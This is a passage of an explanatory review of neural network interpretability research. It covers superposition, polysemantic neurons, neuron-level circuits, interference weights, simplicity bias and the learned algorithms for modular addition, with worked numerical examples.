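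Muon alone didn't remove the outliers, but Muon with both changes did. A longer run on a trillion tokens also stayed free of them. The full method added about 2% to training time. The comparison doesn't include Adam with both changes, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to Muon. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) makes the same point about separating the optimiser's effect from the architecture's.

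Architecture can have a large effect even with Adam. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) compares transformer blocks in 7-billion-parameter models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Kurtosis, as the paper measures it, averaged more than 600 with a standard block but peaked below 10 with a redesigned one, at a similar loss. Increasing ε in the standard model also brought the peak below 10, but slowed training. A larger ε makes each weight's steps depend less on its own gradient history, so this result is also evidence that Adam's separate scaling of each weight's steps contributes to high kurtosis.

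An optimiser that treats all directions alike can still produce a model with outliers. Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) compared six optimisers in *Beyond Outliers*, using the ratio of the largest value to the median. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest, even though Singh's analysis puts both among the optimisers whose updates rotate with the weights. Larger step sizes increased the ratio for every optimiser. In fine-tuning, *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found that Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four benchmarks, but slightly higher kurtosis on at least one other.

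These experiments measure how large the coordinates are, not whether a person can describe them. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders line up with the large coordinates, but the connection needs more testing. Muon leaves the MLP's nonlinear function in place, so a model trained with Muon should still have special axes in its MLP neurons, even if its residual stream has none.

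### Circuits made of neurons

The MLP's neurons and its output to the stream carry closely related information in different coordinates, but only the neurons have a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B using four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement. The simplest begins "The parents" and continues with "are". A harder one begins "The athlete that the managers like", where the correct verb is "does" even though the nearest noun is plural. Each sentence had a counterpart with the subject switched between singular and plural.

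For each kind of sentence, the researchers used 300 pairs to rank the model's components by their influence on the choice of verb. They kept the highest-ranked ones as a circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs. The test replaced every component outside the circuit with its average value. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one, the score is

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing),

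where "nothing" means that every component has its average value. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with nothing and 3.6 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. A second score, completeness, comes from averaging out the circuit and keeping everything else. It should be close to 0, since otherwise the circuit has left out parts that can do the same job. Faithfulness in this sense is weaker than in the earlier definition, because both scores compare only outputs.

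Circuits made from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those made from MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear function explains the difference. Each output coordinate is a weighted sum of many neurons, so one neuron's effect spreads over many coordinates. Earlier studies had compared sparse autoencoders with MLP outputs, which made the model's own units look like a worse basis for circuits than they are.

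The ranking method also affects circuit size, because a poor ranking fills the circuit with neurons that barely matter. The researchers first used Integrated Gradients, which moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value in the counterpart sentence to its value in the original, averages the gradient of m over these steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. The hundredfold difference already appeared with this method, but circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

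They then used RelP, which holds the attention weights and some other nonlinear factors at their values for the current sentence. This gives a linear approximation of the model, so a single gradient calculation is enough to rank the neurons. With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap with sparse autoencoders closed. The researchers tested the chosen neurons in the original model, so the approximation affected only which neurons they selected. MLP activations also gave the smaller circuits when the ranking didn't use counterpart sentences. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the conclusions.

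A second task asked for the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the method found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen number changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

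This shows that some individual neurons have understandable effects, but the 23 were selected. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are even harder to interpret, because reaching 80% faithfulness in the verb task required about 100,000 of them.

### Why an aligned neuron need not encode a human concept

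Even a network with random weights has special axes if it uses ReLU. A researcher therefore knows which coordinates to examine, but not what they will encode. Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main function needs separate evidence. Bird cautions that clusters along the axes suggest one concept per neuron but don't prove it. To check, a researcher has to divide the data into meaningful categories and see whether each has its own neuron. Some designers have tried other activation functions, such as SoLU, to encourage single-purpose neurons more strongly than ReLU does.

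Neurons from two training runs match only partly, even after reordering. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, allowing only reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons at the join. Accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers, so many neurons had a rough counterpart in the other network. But allowing any linear mixture at the join worked noticeably better, which means that some of what one network encoded in single neurons was spread across several in the other.

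Some neurons in the Dallas circuit are easy to find but don't match the obvious concept. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the group that makes the model answer "Austin" includes a neuron for words ending in "un".

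## Why limited capacity can reward overlapping features

A layer may have fewer neurons than there are useful features to encode. In the earlier example, a layer of two neurons encoded "inside a quotation" and "in French", and weighted sums recovered both exactly. If the same two neurons also had to encode "about sport", no weighted sums could recover all three features exactly. The network would have to leave one out or let them overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition can give a lower loss than leaving features out.

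### A model that compresses and rebuilds its input

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in a network small enough to analyse mathematically. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

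Column i of the weight matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in the hidden layer that encodes feature i. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it wrote it. The biases b are constants that the network adds before the ReLU. The loss is the average over inputs of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues chose such sparse features because real ones seem to be rare. Most words in a text, for example, don't refer to Martin Luther King.

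When the network reads feature i, it gets

Wᵢ · h = ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ.

The second part is interference from other features. It disappears if the features' directions are perpendicular, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, so a network can encode many more than m features if it can tolerate or remove a little interference.

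A version without the ReLU never gains by overlapping features, and encodes only the m most important ones. With the ReLU, the result depends on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it encoded four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it encoded all five, arranged as a pentagon.

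### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, two equally important features share one hidden dimension. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its value when active is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The network could give the whole dimension to the first feature, with W = [1, 0]. It then rebuilds the first feature perfectly. For the second it can do no better than always output the average value, p/2. The average of x² for a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the loss is the variance of the second feature:

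p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, the network could store the two features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no biases. The hidden activation is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is 0, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. The network makes mistakes only when both features are active. If they are 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6. The two squared errors therefore add up to 1/3 on average when both features are active, which happens with probability p², so the loss is p²/3.

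Sharing is better when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which means when p is below 4/7.

| Probability p that a feature is active | Loss with one feature dropped | Loss with both sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Dropping a feature causes error every time that feature appears, while sharing causes error only when both features appear together. As features become rarer, these joint appearances become rarer much faster. The ReLU is essential because it sets the unwanted negative signal to zero when only one feature is active. Without it, the same opposite weights would give a loss of 2(p/3 − p²/4) even with the best biases, exactly twice the loss from dropping a feature, however rare the features were.

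Elhage and colleagues also varied the relative importance of the two features. The best solution changed abruptly between ignoring the second feature, having both features share the dimension, and giving the dimension entirely to the second feature.

The shared dimension is harder to read than a dedicated one. A hidden activation of 0.5 could mean that the first feature is 0.5 and the second is absent, or that the first is 0.8 and the second is 0.3. Someone who looks at positive and negative activations separately, as Cammarata does, would still find one main feature for each sign. The pentagon is harder to read this way because its five directions can't all line up with the four positive and negative directions of two axes.

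### How a network divides its dimensions

With more features, the network has to divide its dimensions among them. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured each feature's share as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. This capacity is 1 for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, 0 for a feature that the network ignores, and 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair of equal length. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

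If giving feature A slightly more capacity would lower the loss by more than taking the same amount from feature B would raise it, then moving capacity from B to A improves the network. At the best allocation, no such move remains, so a little extra capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature with a fractional share of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity reduces the loss by more than this common amount until its share reaches 1, and gets none if even the first small amount reduces the loss by less.

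Scherlis and colleagues solved a case in which a network must compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with too few neurons. The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The answer also depends on each feature's kurtosis k, this time calculated over its values on different inputs. A feature that is usually zero and occasionally large has a high kurtosis. For k above 3, the best capacity is

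Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (k − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1. The number λ is set by the requirement that the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

For example, take two dimensions, a kurtosis of 11, and four features with importances 2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the formula gives capacities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 2. The most important feature gets its own dimension, the middle two share one, and the network does not represent the last. If the kurtosis were 3 or less, sharing would never help, and one of the middle two would get the whole second dimension.

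Sparsity matters here because the loss has two parts. One, with weight k − 1, penalises errors in representing the real features. The other, with a fixed weight of 2, penalises responses to combinations of features that are irrelevant to the task. When k is large, the network gains more from representing extra features than it loses from the false responses.

A network may divide its capacity unequally among features even when they are equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines this case in Elhage and colleagues' toy model and describes a partial phase, in which the network encodes more features than it has dimensions but drops some.

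### Superposition and the size of language models

Language models represent more than fifty thousand tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, so the representations have to overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that this overlap helps explain scaling laws, the regular fall in loss as models get larger.

One study used a toy model in which some features are more common than others, and used weight decay to control superposition, the overlap between the vectors that encode features. Ordinary weight decay shrinks these vectors, and the network drops the rarer features. Reversing it pushes each vector towards length 1, so the network keeps nearly all the features but their vectors overlap.

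Among toy networks of the same width, those with stronger superposition had lower loss. With little superposition, the loss came mainly from features the network had dropped, so how the loss fell as width increased depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the loss was inversely proportional to the width m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

The explanation is geometric. If ν vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

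√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))),

which is close to 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. For 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions it is about 0.03, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The loss depends on squared overlaps, so it falls in proportion to 1/m.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the matrix that produces the output scores, the average squared overlap between the tokens' vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. They fitted the part of the loss that depends on model size to 1/m^α and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. At that rate, doubling the width removes about 47% of this part of the loss.

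The researchers conclude that superposition benefits language models, and suggest encouraging it so that smaller models can match larger ones. If they are right, improving performance this way would conflict with efforts to make features easier to separate. But they varied superposition only in the toy model. For the language models, they treated tokens as the features and did not examine features in the inner layers. The exponent could also have another cause, since an earlier theory they cite predicts the same 1/m law when many parameters noisily perform the same function and their errors average out.

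### Connections that do nothing useful

Overlap also affects the connections between features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. They added an error term to correct for what the transcoder missed.

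They then multiplied the model's matrices together to find its virtual weights, the direct effects of each token, position or feature on every other unit it can influence. All of the about 331 million virtual weights depend on a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so training cannot set each one independently. Improving one connection changes others, and some of the resulting connections, called interference weights, are useless or harmful.

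For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". Yet the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A person reading the weights would mistake this for a pattern the model had learned. Errors in the transcoder's features can't explain the weight, because the example involves only tokens.

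The researchers scored each weight in two ways:

- Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the model's predictions. They estimate how much the output probabilities would change without it.
- Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight. It is negative for a harmful weight.

If a weight adds an amount a to the score of one output token, its effectiveness is the average of ½a²p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose one weight adds 3 to the score of "utions", which has a probability of 0.001, and another adds 1 to the score of "E", which has a probability of 0.3. Their effectiveness is about 0.0045 and 0.105. The smaller weight is over 20 times as effective because other parts of the model have already made "utions" very unlikely.

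In the trained model, some large virtual weights were useful and others were not. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text correctly favoured pieces of Chinese characters. A weight's effectiveness was a better guide to its usefulness than its size. The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful, and in each group of connections the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. But moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

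Many weights were unnecessary. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the model's loss was 3.38, and guessing every token with equal probability would give 8.32.

The remaining weights were still far too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many of these effects were tiny. Turner and colleagues estimated that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take only 2.43% of the virtual weights, but that is still about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which may differ from the effect of removing them together.

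They suspect the problem lies more in their choice of units than in their scores, since the same computation can need many connections between one set of units and few between another. Some of their transcoder features were also polysemantic. But the experiment shows that readable features aren't enough to make a network's connections readable.

### Mixed neurons in layers with room to spare

A neuron can respond to several unrelated features even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte et al. (*What Causes Polysemanticity?*) call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to the random initial weights.

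Before training, one neuron will by chance respond slightly more strongly to a given feature than the other neurons. Training can strengthen this small advantage until that neuron represents the feature. If the same neuron also starts with the strongest response to a second feature, it may come to represent both. With m neurons, the chance that two particular features start with the same strongest-responding neuron is 1/m, so n features give n(n − 1)/(2m) such pairs on average. For 256 features and 1,024 neurons, that is about 32 pairs, even though there are four neurons for every feature.

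Some of these feature pairs separate later because sharing a neuron causes errors. Others can persist if the two features push the neuron in opposite directions and rarely occur together, because a ReLU at the output can then distinguish them. Lecomte et al. found that regularisation and noise in the neurons can each produce incidental polysemanticity. Both can favour concentrating a feature in one neuron, which makes the network easier to read unless two features end up in the same neuron.

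Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. Their networks had to recover 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, from inputs that compressed them into 64 dimensions. They called a neuron monosemantic if its strongest response to any one feature was more than 99.9% of the sum of its responses to all features.

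With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates (step sizes) reached the same loss. Those trained at low rates had many neurons that responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had a neuron that was nearly monosemantic. Networks didn't drift from one type to the other after the loss levelled off, so Jermyn and colleagues think the two types are at separate low points of the loss, with no path of equal loss between them.

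The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which probably keep them inactive unless their own feature is present. So the researchers started every bias near −1 and let it shrink towards zero until neurons began to activate. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with a similar or slightly lower loss. About 65 neurons still responded to many features. These neurons passed along an approximate copy of the input, which the network used to adjust its confidence in each feature.

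In these wide networks, the mixing was therefore an accident of how training started and proceeded, and the researchers could remove most of it without raising the loss. In another task, computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks even had lower loss.

### When readability and performance conflict

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons, which shows where the conflict begins. They compared networks that started with negative biases, which made them more monosemantic, with networks that started with biases around zero.

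| Number of neurons, for 512 features | Loss of the more monosemantic networks |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No measurable difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Slightly lower |

They tentatively interpret polysemanticity as a way of coping with too few neurons. When there are enough neurons for every feature, giving each feature its own works better on this task. But even the narrow networks could gain some monosemantic neurons with little or no loss in performance, so not all the mixing that training produces is needed to cope with the shortage.

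Limited capacity creates a conflict between readability and performance when a layer of fixed size has fewer dimensions than useful features, and those features are rare enough to share dimensions with little interference. In the two-feature calculation with p = 0.1, requiring one feature per dimension makes the loss about nine times higher and leaves one feature unrepresented. If the two features were active 90% of the time, dropping one would both lower the loss and make the dimension more readable.

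Widening the layer can remove the conflict, but it takes more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to save computation by deleting connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that ordinary, fully connected layers did better with the same amount of computation. Later researchers have had more success by letting training choose which weights to keep.

It's hard to tell how much of the feature mixing in a real network comes from a shortage of dimensions, because nobody has a complete list of the network's features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that polysemantic neurons also appear in layers with spare room, so finding them doesn't prove a shortage. A specified method that recovers more features from a layer than it has dimensions would be stronger evidence. Some researchers now argue that the polysemantic neurons in early vision models,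 which helped inspire the idea of superposition, were misread. Lecomte et al. call for measuring how performance changes with the amount of polysemanticity in trained networks, which would show how much of it is avoidable.

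## Which solutions gradient descent reaches first

Researchers call an inductive bias implicit when it comes from the training procedure and not from a term in the loss.

The starting weights are one source of implicit bias. In the earlier example of two weights that have to add up to 2, training from (0, 0) ended at (1, 1). From (2, −2) it ends at (3, −1), because training never changes the difference between the two weights. Weight decay, an explicit penalty, also selects among solutions that fit equally well. A small amount shrinks the difference at every step, so both runs end close to (1, 1).

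Developers usually calculate each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds a little noise to each step. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes a result in which this noise helps a network learn which inputs the answer depends on. How much it helps depends on the step size and batch size.

### Strong patterns before weak ones

Suppose a pattern in the data has strength s, and a network with two layers encodes it as the product of two weights, a and b. The loss is ½(s − ab)². If the weights start out equal and training takes very small steps, the product p = ab grows at the rate

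2p(s − p).

The growth is slow while p is small, and faster for larger s. If one pattern has strength 2 and another has strength 1, and both start from p = 0.001, then at time 2.5 (the step size times the number of steps) the network has learned 92% of the strong pattern but only 13% of the weak one. With a single weight in place of the product, it would have learned 92% of both, so the network learns the strong pattern first because it multiplies weights across layers.

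Researchers have described several such tendencies, and each predicts something different about interpretability.

| What training tends to produce | What this predicts about interpretability |
|---|---|
| Functions that vary slowly with the input (low-frequency functions) come early | Early behaviour has a short description, and sharp exceptions come later |
| Weight matrices of low rank, which use few directions | There are fewer directions to examine, but rotation preserves rank, so neurons can still be mixed |
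| Weights with a small sum of squares | Unneeded connections shrink, but in a linear layer this doesn't favour single-purpose neurons |
| Features that are easy to decode come before hard ones | The most prominent readable features are the easy ones, and researchers may miss the others |

Evidence of this ordering comes from both small and large networks. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a finding that, early in training, a linear classifier can account for most of a highly nonlinear network's predictions. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, reports that networks first learn differences between class averages, then correlations, then more complicated statistics. Language models form a small subnetwork early on that predicts each token from the one before. *Position* also raises the possibility that the apparent bias towards simplicity is a bias towards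 patterns that are frequent in the data, if those patterns happen to be simple.

### Which of two redundant features a network uses

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied what happens when two features predict the label equally well. They made images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on them. To measure how well a network represented a feature, they froze the network and trained a linear decoder to recover the feature from its activations.

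Before training, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. When colour and shape each determined the label, the trained networks represented colour much better than shape. When shape and texture each determined the label, the networks represented shape better than texture. In AlexNet, the less well represented feature sometimes became harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

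An easy feature can also displace a more accurate one. In a second task, the inputs were lists of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature needed only a weighted sum of these values, while the hard one needed a nonlinear combination. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks sometimes suppressed it in favour of an easy feature that predicted the label less reliably.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Each image joined a handwritten 0 to a car, or a handwritten 1 to a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Every network in the original 2020 study relied entirely on the digit, and neither larger networks nor adversarial training changed this. The 2026 paper reports a way to get networks that use the vehicles, by treating the highest-ranked directions in the weights as the most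 important features.

More data can change which feature a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to state and needs 0.5 bits of corrections per example, while a better rule takes 220 bits and needs 0.1. The better rule gives the shorter total description only when there are more than 500 examples. Marty and colleagues found that, as the data increased, networks moved between features in the same order as an ideal compressor. They also found that limiting the data sometimes helped, because it kept the network from learning complex but unreliable cues.

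### Unequal representation of features the network has learned

The imbalance between features remains even when the task requires both, so competition between them can't fully explain it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute two unrelated features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on new data.

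The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%. Yet both representations affected the output. Moving the activations along the direction for either feature reversed the network's answer for that feature on every test item, without changing its answer for the other unless the move was extremely large.

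Lampinen and colleagues traced the gap to two causes:

- The network learns the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap.
- A hard feature has more possible encodings. "Exactly one of X and Y is true" can be built from "X but not Y" and "Y but not X", or from "X or Y" and "not both". These leave different patterns in the activations, so any one measurement misses some of them.

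The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs. Features present in 10% of examples also explained less variation than equally difficult features present in half of them.

There are exceptions. ResNets trained on images of single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. Networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, ended up slightly favouring the hard feature. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that networks learned simpler mappings faster in most settings, but that a ResNet trained on images with Adam learned more complex ones faster.

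This is a problem for common interpretability methods. Researchers often simplify a layer by keeping only the few directions along which its activity varies most. In the 2024 experiment, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly with only two directions, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until it had at least four. Neurons that encoded the hard feature also tended to respond more strongly to the easy one, so a label based on a neuron's strongest responses could easily omit the hard feature.

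### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition, the task in Levine's clock-face example, is the best-studied case in which training reaches a solution people can interpret. In addition modulo 12, as on a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3.

Doing this with angles means multiplying each number by 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. Their sum is 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, and 90 degrees is the position of 3.

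A network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle. The cosine of the summed angle is

cos 210° × cos 240° − sin 210° × sin 240° = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0,

and a similar formula gives a sine of 1. These are the coordinates of 90 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The score is 1 for c = 3, but 0.87 for its neighbours 2 and 4, so the correct answer leads by only 0.13.

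A second circle widens the gap between the correct answer and the others. If consecutive numbers are 150 degrees apart on this circle instead of 30, the correct answer still scores 1, but 2 and 4 now score −0.87. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. A circle's frequency is the number of times the full set of numbers goes around it, which is 1 for the first circle and 5 for the second.

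In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this structure in a small transformer trained with weight decay to add pairs of numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs, and it soon answered all of those correctly. It failed on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking.

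The transformer used five main frequencies. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in each neuron's activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. These interventions show that the network used waves at these frequencies to produce its answers.

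The researchers also tracked how much the output depended on the five frequencies during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using those frequencies. Over the next 8,000, the wave-based circuit gradually formed while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Weight decay then removed what remained of the memorised solution, and accuracy on new pairs suddenly rose.

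### Disagreement about the algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes other networks that use similar circles but average the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, as do 5 and 10, and the average of each pair lies in the direction of 225 degrees. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their average lies at 45 degrees, on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network has to identify which line the average is on.

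The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles. In one network trained on addition modulo 59, accuracy was 32.8% with one circle kept and 91.4% with three. Zhong and colleagues called the averaging method the Pizza algorithm and the angle-adding method the Clock. They found that small changes in the architecture or training settings could switch a network from one to the other, and some networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

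Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later disputed that the Clock and Pizza are separate algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), they studied 703 trained networks, as well as the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had released. The first-layer neurons in both the Clock and Pizza models formed nearly the same disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

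*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a description that covers both. The neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network combines these sets. An exact version for the 12-hour clock would use remainders. If the answer leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4, it must be 3. The networks use looser sets, and the number of frequencies they need grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

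Researchers agree that the circles exist. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found them, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports similar waves in networks that read one number at a time. But even in a network this small, researchers could read the features long before they agreed on how the network used them.

### Why waves form

Networks can solve modular addition without single-frequency neurons, so the task alone doesn't explain why these neurons appear. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains them by the size of the weights. The margin is the smallest difference, across all examples, between the score of the correct answer and the highest score of any wrong answer. A network can usually increase its margin by making all its weights larger, so margins are best compared between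 networks whose weights have the same total size.

Once a network answers every example correctly, a larger margin lowers the loss further, but weight decay penalises the larger weights this requires. Training with both therefore favours solutions that get a large margin from small weights. When weight decay is very weak, the solution with the lowest total loss has close to the largest margin possible for the size of its weights.

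Morwani and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons, every solution with the largest margin has exactly one frequency per neuron and uses every frequency at least once. Solutions whose neurons mix frequencies can also answer every example correctly, but with smaller margins. The proof assumes that the network trains on all possible pairs, that its neurons square their inputs, and that the penalty adds up the cubes of the neurons' weight sizes instead of the usual squares. The proof also doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of its 56 possible frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that adding layers, or letting the network learn its own initial representation of each number, greatly reduced the number of frequencies.

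The theorem describes the best solution, not how training gets there. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived the early steps from the statistics of the training data. Each neuron has three lists of weights, one for each input number and one for the answers, and each list is a mixture of waves. Early in training from small weights, each frequency grows almost independently of the others. If a frequency has the same strength x in all three lists and the waves line up, x changes at the rate

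Cx² − λx,

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. With C = 1 and λ = 0.1, a frequency that starts at 0.2 grows at a rate of 0.02, while one that starts at 0.05 shrinks. The larger a surviving frequency becomes, the faster it grows, so one soon dominates the neuron. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, likewise proved that random differences in the starting weights decide which frequency wins. In their experiment with 23 numbers, each of the 512 neurons ended up with one frequency, and together they covered all 11.

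Wang and colleagues also varied weight decay after giving 10% of the training pairs random answers.

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Memorises all training pairs, with 0% accuracy on new pairs |
| 0.0001 | Memorises the random answers but also solves almost all new pairs |
| 0.0005 | Solves new pairs and ignores the random answers |
| 0.001 | Fails to learn |

Weight decay therefore explains much of the shift towards the wave-based solution in these experiments. The memorised and wave-based solutions both fit the training pairs, but weight decay gives the wave-based one a lower total loss, which pushes gradient descent towards it. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regulariser.

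### Resistance to solutions built from separate parts

Modular addition has only one rule to learn, but many other tasks involve several independent properties. The most readable solution to such a task would be compositional, meaning that it handles each property separately. Gradient descent can fail to find compositional solutions because it uses every input that helps predict the answer.

Suppose a network is trained to report an object's colour, and every red object in the training data is round and every blue one is square. If the colour and shape signals are equally strong, a linear network that starts from zero weights will get half its answer from each. When it is shown a red square, the contribution from shape will cancel the contribution from colour. A network that used only colour would have the same training loss and would get the red square right.

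Gradient descent increases every useful weight, but the weight on the strongest signal removes most of the error before the others have grown much. If the colour signal is three times as strong as the shape signal, colour will contribute 90% of the answer and shape 10%, because colour's weight and the input it multiplies are both three times as large. This may help explain why Hermann and Lampinen's networks mostly represented one of two redundant features.

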